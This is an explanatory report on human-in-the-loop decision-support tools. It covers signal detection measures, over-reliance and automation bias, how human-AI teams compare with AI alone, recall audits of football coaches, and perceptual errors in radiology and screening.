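# Human-in-the-loop decision support: when automated analysis improves human judgement

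## What decision-support tools do and how their value is judged

A decision-support tool is software that records events, analyses data or recommends an action while a person makes the final decision. Radiologists use such tools to read scans, judges in some courts see a computed estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, pilots fly with systems that warn of a failing engine, and coaches review matches on video. A human is in the loop when a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. The hope is that person and software have different weaknesses and that each will make up for some of the other's. Whether this works depends on what people forget, miss or weigh badly in the particular task, and on whether they can tell the tool's good advice from its bad.

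### Remembering, computing, detecting

The simplest decision-support tools record what happened. A football coach who wants to know how the second goal came about can replay the match instead of relying on memory. The recording includes no assessment of whose fault the goal was. Logs and tracking data serve the same purpose.

Other tools, such as credit scores, forecasts and medical risk scores, compute a result from a set of inputs. A credit score uses fixed weights to combine a borrower's payment history and debts into a single number, which a loan officer considers when making a decision. The officer may already know every input, in which case the score adds only a consistent way of weighing them.

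Detection tools search an image or a stream of signals for something a person might overlook. The legal article *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* describes an everyday case in which an application classifies a photograph of a skin lesion as benign or malignant, and the doctor looks at both the photograph and the classification before making the diagnosis.

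Products do not always fit under one job. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, a 2026 survey of 1,482 device listings, puts software that finds lesions, caries or fractures in one category and software that mainly produces risk scores, alerts or predictions in another. A program that reads a scan only to move urgent patients up the queue therefore counts as prediction. Anyone choosing a tool still needs to distinguish between jobs, because the tool's job has to match the weakness in the user's judgement. Video, for example, does little for a coach who remembers the match perfectly but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

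### Four stages that software can take over

Tools that do the same job can take over different amounts of a decision. The usual framework comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to completely.

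When a patient arrives at a hospital, staff routinely compare the drugs the patient takes at home with the hospital's own orders. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a 2026 review, maps this task onto the model's stages. Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner comes in with a broken hip.

1. **Gathering:** software pulls the pharmacy's and the family doctor's records into one list.
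2. **Analysing:** it compares the lists and marks the blood thinner as missing from the hospital's orders.
3. **Choosing:** it recommends leaving the drug out until after the operation.
4. **Carrying out:** it updates the medication list and notifies the ward.

A human is in the loop if a recommendation needs their approval before it is carried out. Software can gather and analyse all the information, and update the list once a pharmacist approves the change, with the pharmacist still in the loop. The pharmacist is no longer in the loop if the system acts before getting that approval. The article on European data protection also describes partly automated systems, which make medical decisions themselves and ask for human input only in certain instances. No human is in the loop for the decisions such a system makes alone.

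Automating the early stages of a decision can also leave people with less basis for judgement in the later ones. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey study of how fair people find automated judging, includes a scale of automation for each stage. At the low end of the scale for information gathering, the computer collects and displays material and offers filters. Further up, it highlights material and then prioritises it. At the top, it gathers, filters and prioritises information without displaying any of it. A judge using a system at that top level still signs the ruling but has nothing to check the computer's output against.

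### Measuring errors

In an invented example, the skin-lesion tool examines 1,000 photographs, of which 50 show a cancer, and flags 45 of those 50. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 90 per cent. It leaves 855 of the 950 harmless lesions unflagged, so its specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, is also 90 per cent. The other 95 harmless lesions set off false alarms. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are therefore true, which gives a positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are true) of 32 per cent. About two in three alarms are wrong, even though the tool is rather accurate, because cancers are rare among the photographs.

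Sensitivity is easy to raise if specificity does not matter: flag everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering, therefore measures two things separately. The first is d-prime, which expresses how well an observer separates signal from noise in the sense of background clutter. The other is the criterion, meaning how much evidence the observer demands before saying yes. In the standard version,

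d-prime = z(share of true cases flagged) − z(share of non-cases flagged),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations. For the lesion tool this gives 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56. If its makers loosened the criterion and left d-prime as it was, the tool could catch about 49 of the 50 cancers, at the price of some 260 false alarms where there had been 95. It would catch more cancers without being any better at telling a cancer from a mole.

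In research on judgement, "noise" means unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same, and this report uses the word in that sense from here on. For example, two dermatologists look at the same photograph, and one orders a biopsy while the other sends the patient home. A fixed formula avoids this problem because the same inputs always produce the same score, although the score may be consistently wrong.

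Once a person and a tool work together, a further set of measures describes what the person does with the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the question and found that researchers still measure it in several incompatible ways. The basic terms are settled enough:

- **Over-reliance** is accepting the tool's advice when it is wrong. The tool classes a melanoma as benign and the doctor sends the patient home.
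- **Under-reliance** is rejecting the advice when it is right. The tool flags the melanoma and the doctor overrules it.
- **Adherence** is how often the person follows the tool at all, right or wrong.

High adherence can be mistaken for success. A doctor who accepts every output of a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time will also be right 90 per cent of the time, without having judged anything. Raees and Papangelis do not count this as appropriate reliance, which requires following the tool more often when it is right than when it is wrong. They also distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A clerk may distrust a system and still have to use it.

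Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. It can lead to two kinds of error. A writer who accepts a spell-checker's wrong correction makes a commission error, while one who overlooks a misspelling because the spell-checker did not underline it makes an omission error. An organisation that reviews only the alarms its staff responded to will miss omission errors, because the tool raised no alarm in those cases.

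### Augmentation and synergy

None of these measures defines how well a tool must do to be worth having. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish two standards. Augmentation means that the person and tool together do better than the person alone. Synergy, which some authors call complementarity, means that they do better together than either does alone.

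One experiment kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. *RareLens* (2026), a study of an AI system for rare disease care, counted how often physicians, the system, and the two together got a case right from end to end.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
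|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Yes | No |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Rare diseases, end to end | 0.8% | 21.3% | 10.0% | Yes | No |

The team's score equals the AI's score, minus the AI's right answers that people changed to wrong ones, plus its wrong answers that they corrected. A tool can therefore pass the first standard and fail the second. On the hotel reviews, the AI alone got 73 in 100 right and the team got 69, so people introduced four more errors than they corrected, but they still scored 14 points higher than they did without the tool. On the birds, people corrected 17 more errors than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it, which would fit both results, though the experiment did not test this.

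The rare-disease figures are the most uncomfortable of the three. Physicians using the tool succeeded about twelve times as often as unaided physicians, but less than half as often as the tool alone. A manufacturer could accurately report the first comparison, and a critic could accurately report the second.

A capable tool may also fail to meet the easier standard. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a randomised trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, even though the model did well when tested alone.

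Which standard applies depends on the alternative. If law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to software, augmentation is the sensible test. Vaccaro and colleagues add the case of rare but very serious errors, where a person who catches a few may be worth having even if average accuracy drops. Where full automation is a real option, a team that performs worse than the AI alone needs some other justification. Synergy hardly applies to a tool that only stores information, such as a match recording, because the tool makes no decisions to compare with the team's.

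### Hedges' g

Experiments measure success in percentages, minutes, exam marks or quality ratings. To compare results, researchers convert them to a common unit, usually Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around the average).

Suppose 20 doctors with a tool average 80 marks on a test, 20 doctors without it average 75, and the standard deviation in both groups is 10. The difference of 5 marks is half a standard deviation, or 0.50. Small samples tend to exaggerate such differences, so a correction reduces this to 0.49. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor with the tool would outscore about 69 per cent of the doctors without it. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small difference, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

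Augmentation is measured by comparing human-AI teams with people alone, and synergy by comparing them with people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. A negative g means the team did worse than the comparison group. In the October 2026 pooled analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *AutoAnalysis*, teams on average did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35).

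The size of g depends on how scattered the scores are as well as on the size of the gain. If the doctors' scores in the example had been half as scattered, the same 5-mark gain would have produced a g of nearly 1. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that a gain in speed and a gain in accuracy are not necessarily worth the same just because they are expressed in the same unit. Someone deciding on a tool should ask for the original measurements as well as g, such as marks, minutes or missed cancers.

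### What the person adds

For a long time, decision-support software was often weaker than the people using it, and the natural question was whether it helped them. On many well-defined tasks, the software is no longer the weaker partner. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias, Proehl and colleagues had professionals with an average of 14 years in their occupation write 1,320 tasks based on real work in 44 occupations. For a subset of these tasks, other experts compared a professional's work with an AI model's without knowing which was which. A score of 50 per cent marks parity. In April 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) that the model scored 84.9 per cent, counting wins and ties. The company has since released newer models.

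Each GDPval task comes with a written brief, which patients and defendants do not, but AI can also have an advantage without one. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) reports on a study in which an AI model outperformed two experienced physicians on real emergency cases, using only the health records available to the physicians at the time.

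The harder question now is what the person adds. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measures how much a person could add. In its mixed set of tasks, the AI was wrong and the human right on only 8.9 per cent of items, so someone who could identify exactly those items would raise the AI's score by almost nine percentage points. Simply combining the human and AI judgements raised it by 0.4 percentage points.

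## Finding out what people forget or misremember

A tool that records events is worth its cost only if people misremember those events badly enough to affect their decisions. A confident, detailed account can be wrong, so people's accounts alone are not enough to establish this. Pansky, Koriat and Goldsmith (2005), writing about eyewitnesses, point out that it is virtually impossible to judge a recollection without an outside record. A recall audit tests memory by logging events, asking people who watched them what happened, and comparing their answers with the log.

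Football suits such audits. Clubs film their matches, and coaches plan training, pick teams and give feedback partly from memory.

### How much football coaches remember

In *Eyewitness Recollection of Sport Coaches* (2008), Laird and Waters showed eight qualified Scottish coaches 45 minutes of a league match between Hibernian and Heart of Midlothian. They chose a seven-year-old match so that the coaches would not know or remember it. Before the film began, each coach received a sheet of definitions, a map of the pitch and the questionnaire, and all of them could take notes. The coaches then answered 30 questions, five in each of six categories, and got 59.2 per cent right.

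Laird and Waters repeated the study in *Eyewitness Testimony in Sport* (1986), in which Franks and Miller gave the same kind of test to physical education students with no coaching experience. The students averaged 42 per cent.

| Category | Coaches, 2008 | Students, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Shots | 95% | 55% |
| Passing | 70% | 27% |
| Set pieces | 60% | 71% |
| Goalkeeper contact | 60% | 33% |
| Crosses | 37.5% | 32% |
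| Possession | 32.5% | 35% |
| All questions | 59.2% | 42% |

The breakdown is more useful than the average because it shows that these coaches could discuss the shots from memory but needed the recording for anything to do with possession. Their scores also varied widely, with the best coach answering 23 of the 30 questions correctly and the worst 11.

The comparison is weak evidence for Laird and Waters' view that the coaches scored 17 points higher than the students because they were more familiar with football. The two groups watched different matches, and one match may have been easier to remember. The coaches had notes, whereas Laird and Waters mention none in their description of the 1986 study. With only eight coaches in the sample, the average for all coaches like them could plausibly lie anywhere between about 46 and 72 per cent. Familiarity also does not explain why the students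 did better on set pieces, or why the three coaches with only a year's experience averaged 71 per cent while the five with more averaged 52. Laird and Waters suggest that the newer coaches had a fresher memory of what their courses taught about which events mattered.

Some later texts describe the 1986 subjects as international-level coaches who recalled only 30 per cent. The subjects were very probably students who recalled 42 per cent. Laird and Waters, who contacted the original author for the questionnaire, reprint the results group by group, and Nicholls and Worsfold, in *The observational analysis of elite coaches within youth soccer* (2016), also call the subjects students. The confusion may come from other work at the University of British Columbia, where Franks ran a football centre. In a memoir of that period, Franks recalls research there concluding that coaches at every level,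 from local to international, could not remember the key events of a match, but gives no percentage.

In *Observational accuracy in sport*, a larger test from the same university, Miller (1989) showed 36 real coaches 15 minutes of international football. On average they recalled no more than 40 per cent of the information about how goals came about, and no more than 20 per cent of what led to shots and missed chances. The figure for shots in Scotland was much higher, at 95 per cent, probably because the questions differed. Remembering that a player shot is easier than remembering how the chance arose, but a coach needs to remember how it arose to plan a training session.

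Miller then gave one group of coaches video training with instructions on what to look for. Two other groups watched the same excerpts without the instructions. Everyone did better on a second test, and the trained group did best. Before buying software, an organisation that discovers a weakness in people's memory should therefore consider whether training would fix enough of it.

Nicholls and Worsfold ran the most thorough of these audits. Six coaches, each with more than 12 years in elite youth football, watched eight full under-18 matches. After each match they reported how often ten players had passed, tackled, dribbled, headed and shot, and how successfully. They too could take notes. An analyst coded the same matches from video, pausing and rewinding. The analyst counted 4,463 actions and the coaches reported 1,730, or 38.8 per cent.

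Which short passes the coaches remembered matters more than how few, since nobody needs to remember all of the roughly 247 in a match. The coaches reported 54 per cent of the failed actions but only 34 per cent of the successful ones. As a result, nearly one in three of the short passes they reported had gone wrong, compared with one in five on the video. A coach who planned the week's training from memory would have spent time on a passing problem that came partly from forgetting the good passes.

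### Why memories go wrong

Part of the explanation is selective encoding, meaning that people store striking events and let routine ones go. The coaches in Nicholls and Worsfold's study reported 76 per cent of shots but only 35 per cent of short passes. Shots are rare, at about ten a match, and can decide the result, so coaches probably pay them more attention. A recall test cannot distinguish events a coach forgot from events the coach never noticed, so failures of attention need a different test.

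People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Miller, Rowe and colleagues (2011), in *Heuristic Reasoning and the Observer's View*, showed 141 sports students 50 slides in three minutes, ten for each of five sports. The football and tennis slides showed famous players, and the netball, running and golf slides showed unknown ones. Straight afterwards, the students estimated how many slides they had seen of each sport. Their estimates averaged 13.2 for football and 12.8 for tennis, but between 10.1 and 10.6 for the other three. Since only football and tennis had famous players, the higher estimates might reflect how memorable those sports are rather than the players' fame. However, the students' own main sport made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against that explanation.

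Miller and colleagues suggest that a referee who has to decide whether a player has fouled persistently may overestimate the number of fouls if the player has a bad reputation, because those fouls are easier to remember.

How hard it is to remember examples can affect people's judgement, as well as how many they remember. Miller and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and others, in which students listed either six or twelve times they had been assertive. Those who listed six rated themselves as more assertive. Finding twelve was hard, and the students who had to do so apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they were not very assertive. By the same logic, if a manager asks a coach to list twelve mistakes by the left back, the coach may think better of the player than if the manager had asked for three.

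People also partly reconstruct their memories, filling gaps with what they expect or learn later, and cannot tell the additions from the original. Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed students a film of a car crash and then asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "hit" each other. A week later they asked whether the students had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" remembered some, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit". An auditor who asks "how did the defence collapse for the second goal?" risks distorting the person's memory in the same way.

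Hindsight bias makes an outcome look more predictable once people know it. Fischhoff (1975) gave readers a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. Watching a match recording does not prevent this bias, because everyone who reviews it knows the score. A coach who later wants to know what was foreseeable needs a forecast written down before kick-off.

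When people look back on an experience as a whole, its most intense moment and its end count for much more than its length, a pattern called the peak-end effect. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds in one trial, and in another for 30 seconds longer, while the water warmed by one degree. Although the longer trial involved more pain overall, 22 of the 32 chose to repeat it. Anyone who relies on remembered experience, such as a doctor asking how bad the pain has been this month, should expect the same distortion. Ratings that the patient records daily avoid most of it.

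### Running a recall audit

These studies suggest a procedure that would work in a hospital or a control room as well as at a football club:

1. Start with a decision that depends on memory, and write questions whose answers could change it. For a coach planning defensive drills, these might be where the team lost the ball and how the opponents' chances began.
2. Define each event in writing and have two people log the recordings independently. Nicholls and Worsfold's two analysts agreed more than 95 per cent of the time on every type of action. If the two logs differ much, neither is fit to judge anyone's memory.
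3. Let people watch as they normally would, with notes if they normally take notes, and question them when they would normally decide. A coach who plans training on Tuesday should answer on Tuesday.
4. Ask each person separately, in neutral words, and accept "don't know" as an answer. Pansky and colleagues describe two opposite failures in witnesses: leaving out a true memory because it seems wrong, and reporting a false one because it seems right. Forcing an answer to every question makes these harder to tell apart.
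5. Compare the answers with the log event by event.
6. Sort the errors by type and direction, then ask which of them would have changed the decision.

The fifth step is easy to skip because comparing totals is quicker. Suppose the log contains ten crosses and the coach reports eight, of which only six match a cross in the log. The coach remembered 60 per cent of the crosses, although comparing totals would give 80 per cent, and a quarter of the reported crosses did not happen as described. The 60 per cent corresponds to the sensitivity of a detection tool, and the share of reports that are true, here 75 per cent, corresponds to its positive predictive value. Nicholls and Worsfold compared totals, so any action that a coach invented would have raised the score, and their figure of 38.8 per cent is therefore an upper limit.

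An audit should also cover several matches, shifts or clinics. Laird and Waters used a single match, so it is impossible to tell how much of the pattern in their results came from the coaches and how much from that game.

### What a log can repair

The football centre in British Columbia responded to its findings by building a log. At first, squad members who were not playing walked around the pitch with clipboards, and staff typed the results into a computer afterwards. Then a technician, Paul Nagelkerke, wrote a program that used the keyboard as a map of the pitch and the number keys for types of event. It put a time code on the video tape's spare audio track, so a coach could go straight from an entry to the footage. Franks recalls that one senior Canadian coach called the centre's work "academia gone mad". Similar systems are now common in the top professional leagues.

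A log of events makes up for what people forget. It keeps events in order, including the dull ones, and gives accurate counts. It also shows the total number of cases, so that people can judge the memorable ones against it. Franks remembers Charles Hughes, later the English Football Association's director of coaching, asking what happened to the other 99 per cent of possessions when a team had 200 and scored from two. A coach will remember the two goals, but hardly anyone could list the other 198 possessions.

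Someone still has to decide what to record. Nicholls and Worsfold agreed on six kinds of action with their coaches, and a run that pulls a defender out of position is not among them. If nobody codes such runs, a player who makes many of them will look idle in the data. Cameras that track every player many times a second reduce the problem, but the data still have gaps. In *TacticAI*, Wang, Veličković and colleagues (2023) began with 9,693 corner kicks from the English Premier League and had to discard 2,517, about a quarter, because the tracking data, event labels and other records did not match.

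TacticAI, which Google DeepMind built with Liverpool FC, was an early attempt to use AI to search such a record. A coach preparing for an opponent's corners tends to remember the ones that led to goals. The system looks for similar corners whether or not anyone remembers them. It represents the 22 players at the moment of the kick as a network, using each player's position, speed, direction, height and weight, and which players are teammates. A neural network trained to predict who will touch the ball first converts this representation into a set of numbers. Corners with similar tactics get similar numbers, even if the players stand in somewhat different places, and the system returns the closest matches.

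Five Liverpool staff (three data scientists, a video analyst and a coaching assistant) judged 50 pairs of corners. On average they found 63 per cent of TacticAI's matches usefully similar, against 33 per cent for a simpler search on the raw data. The system also suggested where players should stand, and in 45 of 50 cases most of the raters thought its changes improved the set-up. These are encouraging results for a search tool, but the raters worked for the club that helped develop it, and nobody tested the suggestions in a match.

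*Video telestration as a pedagogical tool for memory recall* (Simmons, Buckley and Francis, 2026) describes telestration, drawing arrows, circles and other marks on video clips, as routine at many elite clubs. It cites a 2020 survey in which 93 per cent of coaches, players and analysts called telestration essential or very important.

Players also forget much of what they see in clips. Simmons and colleagues followed 14 academy players aged 14 to 16 through 16 weeks of pre-match video sessions and tested them the following week on what the sessions had covered. The median score was 44 per cent for plain clips and 54 per cent for annotated ones. It reached 64 per cent when players led the annotated sessions and had a short refresher. All the plain sessions came in the first eight weeks, so practice with the tests may account for some of the improvement. Even with annotations, the players forgot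 nearly half of the material within days, so an analyst who has the whole match on file has to choose a few clips, and that choice strongly influences what the team remembers about the match.

People may judge poorly even when they have a good record of what happened. Pappalardo, Cintia and colleagues (2017), in *Human Perception of Performance*, studied the marks out of ten that reporters at three Italian sports newspapers gave to players in 760 top-division matches. They trained a program to predict the marks from 150 measurements of what each player did, such as passes, tackles and shots. The correlation between its predictions and one newspaper's marks was about 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match. It rose to 0.68 when they added context, including the final result and the bookmakers' expectations. The marks from any two newspapers correlated at 0.76.

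Context mattered most for defenders and midfielders, whose work is harder to notice than a goal or a save. For them, the team's goal difference counted for more than anything the player had done. Some of this may be fair, because event data miss much of what good defenders do, and a solid performance against a strong team deserves a higher mark. But Pappalardo and colleagues found that a program that checked only eight features for unusually high or low values did as well as the one with all 150 technical measurements. The reporters seem to have based their marks on a few conspicuous facts, and giving them more statistics would not necessarily have changed that. Whether a fixed formula would weigh the facts better is a separate question.

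## Finding out what people fail to see

A coach who does not report a defender's run may have forgotten it or never noticed it, and the two problems need different tools. Someone who forgot can go back to a recording, but a recording may not help someone who overlooked something, since a radiologist can miss a tumour while looking at the scan that shows it.

### Looking without seeing

People who are concentrating on one thing often fail to notice another, even if it is large and in plain view. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking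 showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

Radiologists overlook real disease in this way, as well as objects with no bearing on a diagnosis, such as a gorilla. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* covers five radiology papers on the subject, in which the unexpected objects included a large breast mass. In *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021), 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and 66 per cent of them missed a breast mass about nine centimetres across. When another 30 radiologists looked for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3 per cent missed it. Experience did not predict which radiologists would see the mass.

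What people see therefore depends heavily on what they are asked to look for, and rewording the request may be cheaper than buying software. A tool that marks only lung nodules would not have flagged the breast mass, and might have made the radiologists focus even more on nodules.

### Losing vigilance

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft spent long flights watching for blips that indicated German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. The chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that they missed more blips the longer they watched, despite extensive training and every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

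Mackworth (1948) asked volunteers to watch a clock pointer for two hours as it moved in regular steps, and to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Researchers have since found the same decline in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

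*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that urging people to pay attention had no effect in Mackworth's experiments, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in vigilance. People also miss fewer signals if the signals are stronger, come at regular intervals or stay visible for longer, up to about four seconds.

These findings are a warning about the common arrangement in which software runs a process and a person watches for its rare failures, because that person has much the same job as the radar operators.

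### Missing what is rare

The X-ray of a suitcase, unlike a blip on a radar screen, stays in view until the screener moves on. People still miss more targets in such pictures when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background, roughly as a baggage screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

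In breast screening, targets are rarer still. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested whether experts are immune to the effect by mixing known cases into a clinic's ordinary workload and also presenting them in a set where cancers were common. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the readers missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic but only 12 per cent of the same cancers in the other set. The researchers caution in their own Scientific American article, *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, that they had chosen the cases specially, so 30 per cent is not the clinic's usual miss rate.

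*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) points out that airport screeners are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, as are drivers watching for road hazards.

### Stopping after the first find

A radiologist who has found one abnormality in an image is more likely to miss a second. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) traces research on this effect back more than 50 years. The older name, satisfaction of search, comes from the original explanation that people are satisfied with one find and stop looking.

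The evidence for early stopping as the explanation is mixed. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes work by Berbaum in which early stopping was not the cause, but Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of it in *Satisfaction of search*. In their task, "Ghosts in the Forest", people searched photographs of natural scenes for semi-transparent faces. Some scenes contained a conspicuous face, some a faint one and some both, so the researchers could compare how well people found the faint face with and without the conspicuous one.

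The size of the effect is uncertain too. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that the usual way of measuring it is biased. As an invented example, suppose people find a faint target in 60 of 100 pictures that contain nothing else. Another 100 pictures also contain an obvious target, which they always find, and the faint target is exactly as easy to find as before. They again find it in 60 pictures, but in 20 of those they find it before the obvious one. An analyst who wants to study second finds might drop those 20 pictures, which leaves 40 finds in 80 pictures, or 50 per cent. The apparent fall comes entirely from dropping those pictures, where the faint target was easiest to find. When Becker and colleagues corrected two of their own data sets for bias, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

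### Two causes of a miss

People can miss something because they failed to see the evidence, or because they saw some but wanted more before responding. The miss rate alone does not distinguish these causes, but signal detection theory separates them by also counting false alarms.

The theory assumes that every case gives the observer some amount of evidence that a target is present. These amounts form a bell curve for harmless cases and another of the same width, but higher on the scale, for true cases. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d-prime. The criterion is a point on the evidence scale.

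Suppose d-prime is 2 and the criterion is neutral, halfway between the peaks. The criterion is then one standard deviation below the peak for true cases and one above the peak for harmless cases, so the observer reports 84 per cent of true cases (hits) and 16 per cent of harmless ones (false alarms).

Now the observer becomes more cautious and raises the criterion by 1, to the peak of the distribution for true cases. Hits fall to 50 per cent and false alarms to 2 per cent. The observer misses three times as many targets, despite being just as able to distinguish them as before. Blurrier images could cause the same fall in hits by reducing d-prime to 1, but false alarms might then stay at 16 per cent.

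| Situation | d-prime | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral criterion | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Stricter criterion | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Blurrier images | 1 | 50% | 16% |

When targets are rare, a stricter criterion can be sensible. If only one case in 100 is a target and the same observer wants to make as few errors as possible, the best criterion is so strict that the observer misses about 90 per cent of the targets. In 10,000 cases, that means about 90 misses and five false alarms, compared with 16 misses and nearly 1,600 false alarms at the neutral criterion. The neutral criterion therefore avoids about 74 misses but adds some 1,570 false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm. It is for doctors and patients to decide how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary follow-up, and search habits that suit everyday life may not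 match their answer.

Many experiments on rare targets fit this account. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically reduces both hits and false alarms, which suggests a stricter criterion. People also give up sooner when they find nothing, Cox adds. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only remedy that increased detection of rare targets was bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms.

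Researchers have long disagreed about whether the loss of vigilance has the same cause. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor measured a fall in d-prime using a clock hand that occasionally paused. *Vigilance and Target Detection* mostly favours the criterion explanation and limits true losses of sensitivity to very demanding tasks, such as spotting faint signals at a fast pace. Klein and Feltmate suggest that people may be daydreaming or looking away. They would then report nothing, which reduces both hits and false alarms and is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with a lower d-prime. Mind wandering may also explain many misses of rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached that conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, from an experiment in which 60 people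 searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials.

An organisation can test its staff by mixing cases with known answers into their normal work, keeping true cases about as rare as usual, and recording both misses and false alarms. If misses rise late in a shift while false alarms fall, a break is an easy first remedy to try, and sharper images are unlikely to help.

### New evidence or a push towards yes

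A detector can raise d-prime if it supplies evidence that the person did not have, such as a pattern too faint for the eye. If the tool's evidence is independent of the person's, and someone combines the two in the best possible way, then

combined d-prime = √(person's d-prime² + tool's d-prime²).

A person and a tool that each have a d-prime of 2 could therefore reach about 2.8 together. With a neutral criterion, hits would rise from 84 to 92 per cent and false alarms would fall from 16 to 8 per cent. Real combinations usually fall short, because the same cases tend to be difficult for both and people do not weigh the tool's evidence perfectly.

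By contrast, a message reminding radiologists how dangerous a missed cancer can be gives them no new evidence about the scan. It may make them more willing to say yes, so that they catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms. That can be worthwhile where misses are serious, but a manager could get the same result with an instruction. A buyer should therefore ask what happened to false alarms in any trial where a tool increased detection. If they rose too, the tool may only have shifted people's criterion for saying yes. Loosening the tool's own alarm threshold involves the same trade-off, and people may also start to ignore the alarms.

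### How marks redirect the search

Detection tools often draw a box or an outline around what they find. A mark in the right place directs the eye to the target. It can also make people search the rest of the image less carefully, because they assume unmarked areas contain no targets.

Kunar (2022) explains in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that earlier research had found computer-aided detection marks helped people when the marks were correct and harmed their search when they were wrong. In Kunar's experiment, people who searched the image before seeing the marks missed fewer targets overall than when both appeared together, and they raised no more false alarms. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, link part of the harm to people ending their search early, which they found when cues were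 relevant to the search.

Marks that give no hint about which item is the target can still help people find it. In *Errors in visual search* (2025), people looked for a letter T among Ls while a computer highlighted every letter. They missed fewer low-contrast Ts with the highlighting, though earlier work had found that such highlighting also slowed people down. The method suits a tray of separate objects better than a mammogram, where a tumour could be almost anywhere.

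A recent breast screening study shows how much worse people can become at finding a target when an AI fails to mark it. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the British screening programme examined 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it.

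Their rate of fixations (pauses of the eye) changed much less, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers missed the cancers because they put less effort into searching. Such a small change seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Readers may also have looked at a suspicious area and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

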